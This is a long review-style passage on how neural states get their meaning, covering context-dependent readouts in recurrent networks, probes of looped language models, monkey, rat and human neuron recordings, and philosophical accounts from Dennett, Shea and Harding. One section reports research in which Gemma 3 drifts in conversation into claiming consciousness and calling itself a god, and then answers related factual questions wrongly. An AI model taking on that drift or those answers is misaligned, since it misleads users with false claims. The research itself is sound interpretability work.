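Suppose a single tanh unit has a self-connection of 2 in a "hold" stage and 0 in an "erase" stage. If the second system gives "hold" a probability of 1, an activity of 0.96 persists. If the probability is 0, the activity drops to 0 at the next step. At a probability of 0.6, the self-connection is 1.2 and the activity settles at about 0.66. At 0.5 or below, the activity decays to 0.

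Shan and colleagues gave the response stages of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti separate weights. Such a network could store the stimulus direction during the delay and reverse it only when it responds. Driscoll and colleagues' networks reversed it earlier and stored the response direction. Both strategies produce the same behaviour, but a remembered position in MemoryAnti stands for the stimulus direction under the first and the response direction under the second.

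The distinction between inputs and weights is not sharp. A unit's sensitivity to the other units is its incoming weights multiplied by the slope of its activation function, and inputs change that slope. With softplus, the slope is 0.98 when a unit's total input is 4 but only 0.02 when it is −4. A rule input that lowers the total from 4 to −4 has almost the same effect as cutting the unit's incoming connections. The distinction also depends on what counts as part of the network. If the network includes the second system in Shan and colleagues' design, the estimated stage is part of the hidden state.

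### One state with several readouts

Even with the same hidden state, input and recurrent weights, the same change in activity can raise one output and lower another. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, describes this with a weighted sum. Let δ be a small change in the hidden state, and let ℓ list a chosen output's sensitivity to each hidden unit. To a first approximation, the output changes by ℓ · δ. If δ = (1, 1), an output with ℓ = (2, −1) rises by 1, and another with ℓ = (−2, 1) falls by 1.

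Shu tested this in a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images. After changing the background texture of bird photographs, Shu weakened the response of one group of 384 units by 10%. The background change then had a larger effect on one choice between two classes and a smaller effect on another, so the group had been working against the background's effect on the first choice and adding to it on the second. A second group showed the opposite pattern. Both choices came from the same run of the network, so neither the image nor the hidden state differed between them. The effects were tiny, at most 0.0004 logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities), but they held on 264 images that Shu had not used to select the groups.

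The same issue arises in looped language models. These transformers pass the hidden state through the same layers several times before predicting the next word, so the recurrence runs over processing steps instead of words. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening blocks of layers, four blocks that repeat and two closing blocks.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn short arithmetic questions and tried to read its hidden states in two ways. The "logit lens" applies the model's final output weights directly to a hidden state, while the "coda lens" first passes the state through the two closing blocks. After the fourth repeating block, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. After the first repeating block, the logit lens produced mostly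 digits, and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the fourth block had lost the numbers. But the closing blocks normally receive that block's output, so they are trained to decode it correctly and have no similar training on the first block's output. The closing blocks also do some computation themselves, so digits in the coda lens do not show that the state already held the answer in a simple form.

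Training also affects how easy a state is to read at different depths. In Ouro, another looped model, training applies the output weights at the end of each loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the logit lens matched Ouro's next word 64% to 71% of the time at the end of a loop but only 1% to 7% in between. For Huginn, the figure was 15% to 25% throughout the loops. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, so it had to produce an output at many depths. This steady level seems to conflict with the sharp swings that Lu and colleagues found, but the two studies used different prompts and measures.

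### Fixed points inside a loop

A looped model can settle down and still have several different hidden states. Suppose that s does not change when it passes through all four of Huginn's repeating blocks:

R4(R3(R2(R1(s)))) = s

The state after the first block, R1(s), also returns to itself after four more blocks, as do the states after the second and third. These three states and s can be four different points, and a readout that works for one may not work for the others. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in many of the models they studied. Each layer approached its own fixed point, so the hidden state kept repeating the same cycle.

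Different words in Huginn settle after different numbers of loops, so the number of completed loops does not show how far every word has settled. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a word's state as settled when it changes by less than 2% from one loop to the next. By this measure, later words sometimes settled before earlier ones.

Looped models also differ in what information the hidden state has to carry. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes "carry loops", where the prompt enters only once, from "re-read loops", where it enters again on every pass. Ouro uses a carry loop and Huginn a re-read loop. Two identical states in Huginn can therefore develop differently on the next pass if the prompts differ.

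### Directions that flip during a conversation

In an ordinary language model, the weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the text and hidden states keep changing. Shu found that changing the form of the prompt can reverse the effect of an edit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model given prompts about two named entities with different attributes, adding the same vector at the same place shifted a measure of the model's choice between "red" and "blue" by +0.0065 logits with one form of the prompt and by −0.0018 with another. These averages over 52 pairs of names are small, since 0.0065 logits changes the odds by less than 1%, but both are clearly different from zero. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the effect depended on the answer words rather than the form of the prompt.

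The information was easy to find in both models. Shu divided the hidden units into four separate blocks and looked for a direction that showed whether two entities had the same attribute or different ones. A direction fitted on one type of question separated the two cases perfectly for new names and another type of question, even within a single block. The code is redundant in that one block is enough to tell the cases apart, but the effect of changing it still depends on the prompt.

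Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and recorded its activity as it processed each answer. From these recordings, they learned a direction separating factual answers from non-factual ones. To measure how well it separated them, they subtracted the false answer's score along this direction from the true answer's score, then added up the differences over all questions. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative total means that the false answers score as more factual than the true ones on average.

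The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The total became negative for new science questions, although the truth of the answers had not changed. One explanation is that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. This resembles the ring in MemoryPro, where the stimulus and the response are equal until the task changes.

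Lampinen and colleagues therefore learned a new direction from examples both with and without the opposite-day prompt. It coped with opposite day but still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model talked about being conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Only questions related to the conversation reversed, and the model's answers changed with them:

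| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the related conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

On general science questions, the model was still 95% accurate after either conversation, compared with 99% before. The direction also still separated true answers from false ones on these questions. Testing the direction on general facts would therefore not reveal that it had stopped working for the conversation's topic.

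Replaying a conversation script from another model had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The researchers think the changes reflect the role the model is playing at that moment, not a lasting change in what it has learned. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and barely present in the 4-billion-parameter one.

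The researchers took these measurements after each answer had appeared, so they do not show that the model uses the direction to choose its answers. In a separate experiment, they learned a direction from the activity just before the answer and pushed the model's activity along it. This made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation. A push that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

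## Recordings from animal and human brains

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network, but an electrode in a brain picks up only the few neurons near its tip. Researchers can still look for effects of context by showing an animal the same stimulus under different rules. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, did this with monkeys while recording from prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules and ignore distractions.

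### One display, two questions

Two macaques, A and F, watched a cloud of moving red and green dots for 0.75 seconds and then looked at one of two targets. A cue signalled whether they should judge the main direction of motion or the more common colour. The two features varied independently, so they could indicate different targets. Over more than 286,000 trials, both monkeys mostly followed the relevant feature and largely ignored the other.

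Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses from in and around the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements. In recording studies, a "single unit" is one real neuron whose electrical pulses, or spikes, researchers could isolate. A multi-unit signal combines spikes from several neighbouring neurons. Combining them could make a code look more mixed than it is, but both kinds of signal gave equivalent results.

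The researchers described each response with a weighted sum:

firing rate = β₁ × choice + β₂ × motion + β₃ × colour + β₄ × context + constant

A neuron that carried only the choice would have a large β₁ and other weights near zero. Some neurons came close to carrying a single variable, but they did not form a separate group. The weights varied continuously across neurons, in nearly every combination.

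The variables were easier to separate across the population. The β₁ values of all the neurons define a direction in the space of firing rates, and the other weights define three more. In monkey A these directions were distinct. While the dots were on, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction towards the target the monkey would pick. Motion and colour also moved the activity, each along its own direction, but these shifts had faded by the time the dots disappeared. The directions were largely the same under both rules, though the rule moved the activity to a different part of the space.

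The irrelevant feature also pushed the activity sideways. When the monkey was judging colour, strong motion moved the activity further along the motion axis than medium-strength motion did when the monkey was judging motion. Yet only the medium-strength motion had much effect on the choice. A filter that stopped irrelevant evidence before it reached prefrontal cortex would not produce this pattern.

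Monkey F was an exception for colour. Its neurons' weights for colour and choice were strongly correlated, so the colour signal looked much like the choice signal, as early filtering would predict. But a weak separate colour signal was also present under both rules, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering in that case.

### How a network can ignore an input it receives

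To find a mechanism, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour inputs, whose strength did not depend on the rule, and a separate input indicating the rule. Its activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, although the sideways movements lasted until the inputs stopped. With the sensory inputs off, the network had a line attractor under each rule, and its position along that line represented the evidence accumulated so far.

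Two coordinates are enough to show how such a network can use one input and ignore another. Let x be the position along the line attractor and y the distance from it. Under either rule, y fades away:

dy/dt = −y

Under the motion rule, y pushes x up as it fades (dx/dt = y). Under the colour rule, it pushes x down (dx/dt = −y). When y is zero, nothing moves, so x can rest at any value. Suppose a pulse of motion adds (1, 1) to the state (x, y), and a pulse of colour adds (1, −1). Starting from (0, 0), the results are:

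| Pulse | Rule | State just after the pulse | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Colour | Motion | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Motion | Colour | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Colour | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Every pulse, relevant or not, first raises x by 1. As y fades, it doubles that change under one rule and cancels it under the other, so the state (1, 1) becomes either two units of evidence or none.

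Under the motion rule, x gains exactly what y loses as the state settles, so x + y stays constant. The final x therefore equals the starting value of x + y, which is the dot product of the starting state with the vector (1, 1). Under the colour rule, x − y stays constant, so the vector is (1, −1). Mante and colleagues call this vector the selection vector, s. A pulse i moves the final position by s · i, so a pulse at right angles to s has no effect on the final position. In their trained network, the line attractor kept roughly the same direction under both rules, while the selection vector turned towards the relevant input and stayed at right angles to the irrelevant one.

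### Two mechanisms that fit the same recordings

The trained network matched the recordings only in broad outline. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the monkeys' data. Each model had a small set of latent variables x, which followed

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t

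Here u is the sensory input, B sets the directions in which u pushes the latent variables, and A determines how the latent variables change on their own. Another weight matrix converts the latent variables into the firing rates of individual neurons.

One type of model let the rule change A but not B, much as in the network of Mante and colleagues, and another let it change B but not A. Both fitted the recordings about equally well, including the sideways movements that had seemed to rule out a change in the inputs. Letting the rule change both A and B did not improve the fit. Letting it change only the starting state made the fit much worse, so the recordings were enough to rule out some explanations, but neither of the main two.

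The best models also needed 13 to 18 latent variables, although the task has only four variables (motion, colour, choice and rule). Each sensory input pushed the activity in three directions instead of one. A more flexible model, which did not require linear dynamics, performed barely better.

Recordings from earlier stages of vision could help decide between the two mechanisms. If the rule changes the inputs to prefrontal cortex, the areas that send those inputs should show some trace of the change. Mante and colleagues found no consistent effect of the rule on firing rates in a motion area of monkey A. But the changes that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues inferred were subtle, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

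### Differences between individual rats

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, used brief, separate pulses of evidence, which make the mechanisms easier to tell apart. Rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sounds, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. Under one rule they had to turn to the side with more sounds, and under the other they had to turn right if most sounds were high and left if most were low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats. Silencing one of these areas in other rats made them less accurate, so the task depends on it.

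A relevant pulse has to move the animal's choice more than an irrelevant one. That means s · i has to differ between the rules, and there are three ways to arrange it. In the example with two coordinates, suppose a relevant pulse is always (1, 1) with a selection vector of (1, 1), so x is 1 just after the pulse and 2 in the end. When the same pulse is irrelevant, the network can cancel it in these ways:

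| What the rule changes | Irrelevant pulse | Selection vector | x just after the pulse | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Input, off the choice axis | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Input, along the choice axis | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, y is 1 whether or not the pulse is relevant, so irrelevant evidence can remain fully visible in the sideways direction even though the rule has changed the input. Pagan and colleagues built networks that used each of the three mechanisms, and others that used mixtures of them. The average activity of these networks looked like that of the monkeys and the rats.

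Timing can distinguish the last row from the other two. With a change along the choice axis, relevant and irrelevant pulses have different effects immediately. With either of the other changes, the difference starts at zero and grows as y fades. In those two cases, if a rat decides based on the position on the choice axis, an irrelevant sound just before the decision should influence it as much as a relevant one, because the network has had no time to cancel the irrelevant sound.

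The rats varied widely in how quickly the difference appeared in their neurons, even though all of them did the task well. In some rats, the speed also differed between location and pitch. The variation matched their behaviour, in that the more slowly the neural difference grew, the less the rule affected the influence of late sounds compared with early ones. The correlation between the neural and behavioural slopes was −0.73 (negative because one measure runs forward from the sound and the other back from the decision). The researchers used sounds from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so noise in the same sounds could not have produced the correlation.

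This measure cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table, because x follows the same path in both. It also assumes a line attractor with linear dynamics near it. Still, the rats spread over a much wider range than artificial networks did. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks by gradient descent, and most used almost only a change of selection vector. As with the flip-flop networks, ordinary training finds only some of the solutions that work.

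### What counts as a change of input

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers describe a network. In a rank-one network, whose units pass each other a single number, the lasting effect of a pulse is proportional to

sum over units of n_i g_i I_i

I_i is the weight from the input to unit i, and n_i is how much the unit contributes to the shared number. The slope of the unit's activation function, g_i, changes with the rule input. This can be described as a change of input, if g_i is grouped with I_i, or as a change of selection vector, if g_i is grouped with n_i. The network and its activity are the same under both descriptions.

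The first grouping describes the network by its units' activities, and the second by the total input each unit receives before the activation function. Mante and colleagues had used the total-input description, in which an input with fixed weights can never appear to change. Pagan and colleagues used the activity description, which is closer to what electrodes measure, because electrodes record a neuron's spikes and not its total input.

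Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, also described networks by their activities. Their trained rank-one networks solved the task only by changing the inputs, while the selection vector stayed the same. To change only the selection vector, they built a rank-three network in which each sensory input had its own latent variable. Such a variable can act as y does in the example, holding the evidence briefly while the rule determines what happens to it. They used this network to propose signs of a changing selection vector that researchers could look for in single neurons and in populations.

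### What mixed neurons make possible

When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it, according to Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016). If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks. The alternative is that the same neurons behave differently in different tasks, which Fusi and colleagues call mixed selectivity.

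Miller and Fusi (2013) explain why a brain would need such neurons. Suppose a monkey has to respond when picture A comes with A′ or B comes with B′, but not when the pairs are swapped. If one neuron is active for A and another for A′, no weighted sum of the two can separate the right pairs from the wrong ones, for the same reason that no linear readout could recover b from a and ab. A third neuron solves the problem if it distinguishes A′ from B′ only after A. Let x be 1 for A and 0 for B, let y be 1 for A′ and 0 for B′, and let the third neuron's activity be xy. The sum

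0.5 − x − y + 2xy

is +0.5 for both correct pairs and −0.5 for both wrong ones.

The benefit grows with the number of variables. Two bits have four combinations, which can be divided into "respond" and "don't respond" in 16 ways. One threshold on a weighted sum of the two bits can produce 14 of these divisions. With three bits it can produce 104 out of 256, and with four, 1,882 out of 65,536. If other neurons carry every product of the bits, and the weighted sum includes them, one threshold can produce every division. Neurons that carry only sums, such as a + b, don't help, because a readout can already form those sums. Researchers therefore distinguish nonlinear mixing from linear mixing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that purely linear mixing is rare in recordings.

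Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for neurons with mixed selectivity in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The population carried information about every aspect of the task, and the researchers could still decode an aspect after eliminating single neurons' selectivity for it. Similarly, an observer can recover b from the code with a in one unit and ab in another, although neither unit represents b alone. In a computer model described in MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, a brain without mixed neurons could learn only a handful of tasks.

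Besides allowing flexible readouts, mixed codes may make information more resistant to noise, as *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues. The paper also predicts that brains will mix features even when no task requires the combination. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to turn towards or away from a visual cue depending on whether it matched one they remembered. Neurons that mixed the current and remembered cues emerged as the mice learned the task.

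If a neuron encodes a mix of variables, a readout trained in only one setting can decode it incorrectly in another. A neuron that encodes a single variable avoids this problem, which helps when the variable, such as a friend's identity, should mean the same thing everywhere.

### Human neurons that respond alike in different stories

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, respond to one person or place across very different pictures. Researchers call them concept neurons, and the best-known example is the Jennifer Aniston neuron. The recordings come from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures.

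Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context changes how such neurons respond. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session they chose two people or places, at least one of which had activated a neuron in an earlier test, and put each into two short stories. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan. The patients learned four stories, then retold each one after seeing a picture showing when it took place.

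One neuron in the hippocampus normally fired about five times a second, but its rate rose to about 25 when a picture of the Argentinian television host Diego Topa appeared, in both of the stories about him. While the patients were learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two identities, and only one of the 33 also fired differently between the two stories. None of the 22 that the researchers could follow during recall fired differently between the stories. Nor did any of the 704 units that had not responded to either identity during learning.

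The researchers also tried to decode the identity and the story from all the units in each session together:

| What the decoder had to identify | During learning | During recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the two people or places | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| Which of the two stories | 46% | 45% | 50% |

Rey and colleagues suggest that humans store the memory of a meeting by activating one group of neurons for the person and another for the place, and that neither group's response depends on the other. This is very different from the hippocampus of rats and monkeys, where many neurons change their responses with the setting or the task. Rey and colleagues speculate that language may have led to the more abstract code in humans.

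Differences between the tasks could explain much of the contrast with the prefrontal recordings. In the dot task, the same display required different responses under different rules. Jackie Chan is the same person in both stories, so a neuron that identifies him need not respond differently. Concept neurons seem less independent of context when a task requires comparisons. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 of these neurons while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only if the patient had to compare the picture with the neuron's preferred concept. On those trials, a response did not mean that the preferred concept was on the screen, although it might still have meant that the patient was thinking of it.

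Familiarity may also matter, because the patients had known the celebrities for years, while the monkeys and mice had learned arbitrary rules for the experiment. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) notes that human concept neurons have their preferences before a new story begins, whereas rodent neurons can acquire theirs while the animal explores a new place. Rey and colleagues did not test responses to unfamiliar people, and nobody has yet given their task to another species.

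The sample was also small for this kind of search. There were 737 units over 21 sessions, so the decoder used only about 35 at a time. If 1% of neurons encoded the story, a random sample of 35 would include none of them about 70% of the time. The result is good evidence that neurons responding to a person don't usually change their responses with the story, but weaker evidence that the hippocampus has no neurons for the story itself.

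More recent recordings suggest that the human brain holds information about both an item and its context. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found that separate populations of neurons represent the two, and that coordinated activity between these populations supports memory for the item in its context. This fits Rey and colleagues' proposal of separate groups. The University of Bonn (2026) points out that researchers still need to test whether disrupting the interaction between the populations would stop a person from recalling the right memory.

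Concept neurons seem selective partly because researchers test them with a small sample of pictures. A neuron might respond to ten of the 10,000 people, places and things that a patient knows. If 100 random pictures include one of the ten, the chance that they include a second is less than 10%, so the neuron would usually seem to represent one thing. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The neuron did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, which suggests some sensitivity to context.

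### Cells that change places

Each place cell in the hippocampus of a rat or mouse fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In another room, the same cell may fire in an unrelated spot or not at all. Neuroscientists call this remapping. An observer has to know which room the animal is in to infer its position from the cell's firing.

Remapping can also happen when the surroundings stay the same. In mice running on a virtual track, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus, switched together between two maps of the same track. This remapping tended to happen when the mice slowed down, so the switches may reflect a change in alertness or attention.

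A recurrent network can do something similar if it has to keep track of two things. Researchers trained networks of 248 units to follow position on a circular track from speed, and to remember which of two hidden conditions the most recent brief cue had signalled. The networks formed two ring attractors, one for each condition, with a ring of unstable fixed points between them. As in the flip-flop task, the unstable points separated the states of a one-bit memory, but here each state was a ring.

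The two rings were nearly parallel, so a switch moved the state by almost the same amount wherever it happened. The rings could have had very different shapes, because the position readout gives the same answer on both as long as the difference between matching points lies in readout-null directions, and with two position outputs there are up to 246 of those. A perfectly uniform shift would have raised or lowered each unit's activity by a constant and left its peak at the same position on the track. The shift varied somewhat around the ring, and many units changed their preferred positions, as the neurons in mice do. One fixed set of readout weights could still recover the position from all the units together.

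### What a sample of neurons leaves out

If a decoder can read a variable from a few hundred neurons on new trials, the information is present in that part of the brain. A failure to decode it is harder to interpret, because the variable may be in neurons the electrodes missed or in a form the decoder cannot read. Redundant codes are also much easier to find in recordings than rare single-unit ones, because when every neuron carries some of the information, any electrode will pick some of it up.

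Many studies pool neurons from different days. Most of the neurons in Mante and colleagues' analysis came from separate sessions, so the population patterns they described were never recorded on a single trial. Pooling preserves each neuron's average response but loses how neurons vary together from moment to moment. Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2024), in *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, found that this loss can matter. Their monkeys steered through a virtual field to the remembered location of a target, with either many or very few visual cues to their speed. Individual neurons responded to variables such as speed and distance in much the same way in both conditions, but in prefrontal cortex the timing of the relationships between neurons changed. When the researchers removed these relationships from the data, a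 decoder for the distance to the target no longer worked across the two conditions in prefrontal cortex, though it still did in a parietal area.

In mice, many neurons' responses can change within days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, a phenomenon called representational drift. A decoder fitted one week may therefore fail the next. This could be because the brain has changed how it reads the neurons, or because the sample is too small for the changes to cancel out, as they could in the simulations of Dinc and colleagues. A recording of a few hundred neurons may not show whether the brain's own readout is stable.

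Unrecorded neurons can also make one mechanism look like another. Suppose an experimenter can measure x in the two-coordinate example but not y. After a pulse of motion, x jumps to 1, then drifts to 2 under one rule and back to 0 under the other. This looks exactly as if a second, slower input had arrived from elsewhere, with a sign that depended on the rule. The experimenter would conclude that the rule acts on the inputs, when it acts on the connection between two parts of the same network.

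## What gives a neural state its meaning

A complete recording of a network's activity is not enough to determine what that activity stands for. In the one-unit memory, the update is h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + 4u_t), the pulses u are +1 or −1, and the output is h. If the unit rests at +0.96, the last pulse was +1. If the input and output weights both change sign, the input weight becomes −4 and the output becomes −h. A +1 pulse then pushes the unit to −0.96, which the output weight turns back into +0.96. Starting from zero, the two networks give the same outputs for every sequence of pulses, but an activity of +0.96 in the second network means that the last pulse was −1.

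The self-connection is still 2, the resting values are still ±0.96, and the unit recovers from small disturbances exactly as before. Someone who knew only these facts could not tell which bit the network held. The answer depends on the wires that connect the unit to everything else. Changing the sign of only one wire separates the pulse that caused a state from the output it produces:

| Input weight | Output weight | Last pulse if the unit is at +0.96 | Output |
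|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +0.96 |
| −4 | −1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| −4 | 1 | −1 | +0.96 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |

When the two weights have opposite signs, the network always outputs the opposite of the last pulse. It is then unclear whether +0.96 stands for the last pulse or for the output.

### A coin machine in two countries

A machine's internal wiring may not determine what its states mean either. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) imagined a soft-drink machine with a "two-bitser", a device that detects US quarters. When the device accepts a coin, it enters a state Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter. In the United States, Q means that a quarter has arrived, so Q is a mistake when a slug causes it.

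Someone then moves the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter but a different design. Nothing inside the device has changed, and it still goes into Q for exactly the same objects. But its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so Q means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and US quarters count as slugs.

According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters or slugs. He applies the same reasoning to human minds, with natural selection in place of the designers. He holds that if the evidence supports two interpretations of a function equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

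In another of Dennett's examples, a community uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions decides whether they are wrong. A network trained only on MemoryPro raises the same problem, because a position on its ring could stand for the stimulus or the response.

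### What an observer can decode

On one account, a state means whatever an observer can infer from it. In both the original memory and the one with two reversed wires, the unit carries one bit of information about the last pulse, but +0.96 indicates opposite pulses in the two networks. Mutual information alone therefore does not give the state's meaning. The observer also has to learn which state goes with which pulse in each network.

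This account still works after the move to Panama, because Q predicts balboas wherever most coins are balboas. It is less able to explain mistakes. Suppose that in the United States 98 of every 100 occurrences of Q come from quarters and two come from slugs. Q indicates a quarter with 98% certainty, and "a quarter or a slug" with complete certainty. If Q means whatever it indicates most reliably, it means "a quarter or a slug", and its occurrence in response to a slug is not a mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces a related difficulty to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who defined information so that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Looser definitions avoid this difficulty.

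Decoding also yields too many meanings. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Similarly, an observer can read the bit from any unit of the lopsided hundred-unit memory, although only one of them stores it.

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued more broadly against calling such correlations a neural code. An experimenter presents stimuli, counts a neuron's spikes and matches the counts to the stimuli. That relationship holds only under the conditions of the experiment, which the spike count does not specify. In primary visual cortex, for example, neurons' responses to the same features change with the animal's task.

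In one of the 27 commentaries the journal published, de-Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers often focus on what they can decode, and said that the important question is what the brain could decode. Brette (2019) replied in *Neural coding* that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, whereas a brain only turns its activity into more activity. For instance, many sensory neurons fire less when a stimulus stays constant, and researchers sometimes say that this adaptation increases the information the neurons transmit. That is true for an observer who knows how the responses have changed, but later neurons cannot determine this because they have no separate access to the stimulus.

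Barack and Jaegle (2019) defended coding analyses as coherent and essential for building models of the brain. They argued that one-way relationships between pairs of elements can combine into a system with loops. Brette answered with an example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn together, but all three lock, and studying the pairs separately would not explain why. The example counts against relating one neuron at a time to one stimulus. It is a weaker objection to analyses of trained networks, where researchers can write down how all the units interact and check the result by intervening.

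Merker, another commentator, wanted to reserve the word "code" for arbitrary assignments, such as the genetic code, where a different assignment would work just as well. By this definition the one-unit memory uses a code, because it works equally well with both wires reversed.

### What the rest of the network does with a state

According to a second account, a state's meaning depends on its effects. In the lopsided memory, only unit 1 affects the stored bit, so only unit 1 represents it. When both wires of the one-unit memory change sign, a state of +0.96 produces an output of −0.96, so its meaning reverses, as it should.

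This account also offers an answer to Brette's example from visual cortex. The neuroscientists Gilbert and Li proposed that higher areas tell visual neurons which calculation to perform, and so interpret the returning signal correctly. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions, and what coordinates those areas.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the idea into tests for language models. Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activity, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. The activity represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if it meets three criteria:

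- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to do its task.
- It can be wrong about the property.

A trained decoder, or probe, tests whether information is present in a network's activity. To test whether the network uses that information, an experimenter removes it in the form the downstream part reads, leaves the rest of the activity unchanged, and checks whether performance drops. To test whether the activity misrepresents something, the experimenter changes it to represent the correct value and checks whether the model's mistake disappears. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this happens because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing only that property, so that the model represents the word as a noun, should correct the classification.

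A state can also be used consistently and still lead to failure. Yetman describes someone who always holds the map of Toronto with its compass pointing the wrong way. This person reliably gets lost, but Yetman argues that they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Similarly, a memory with one reversed wire is always wrong on the flip-flop task, but it would always be right if the task were to report the opposite of the last pulse.

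How the system uses a state internally doesn't determine which of these is the task. It also doesn't determine when Q is a mistake in the coin machine, which releases a drink after Q in both countries, because that depends on what the machine is for.

### What training or evolution favoured

In a third account, the purpose comes from the system's history. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. Shea calls producing such an outcome a task function. A state may correlate with many things, and its content is the one whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system performs that function.

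History can locate an error that the present network leaves open. Take the one-unit memory with an input weight of −4 and an output weight of 1, and suppose that a −1 pulse has just set the unit to +0.96. The network could have reached these weights in three ways:

| Original task and weights | Later damage | What +0.96 stands for | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the last pulse (4, 1) | Input wire reversed | +1 | In the state |
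| Report the last pulse (−4, −1) | Output wire reversed | −1 | In the readout |
| Report the opposite of the last pulse (−4, 1) | None | −1 | Nowhere |

All three networks are now physically identical. On a historical account of meaning, one misrepresents the pulse, another represents it correctly but produces the wrong output, and the third works correctly.

The coin machine's makers built it to detect quarters, but its owners in Panama keep it because it accepts balboas. A defender of a historical account has to say when the new function replaces the old one. Harding notes that the same problem arises for language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then often tune them for other goals. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as training.

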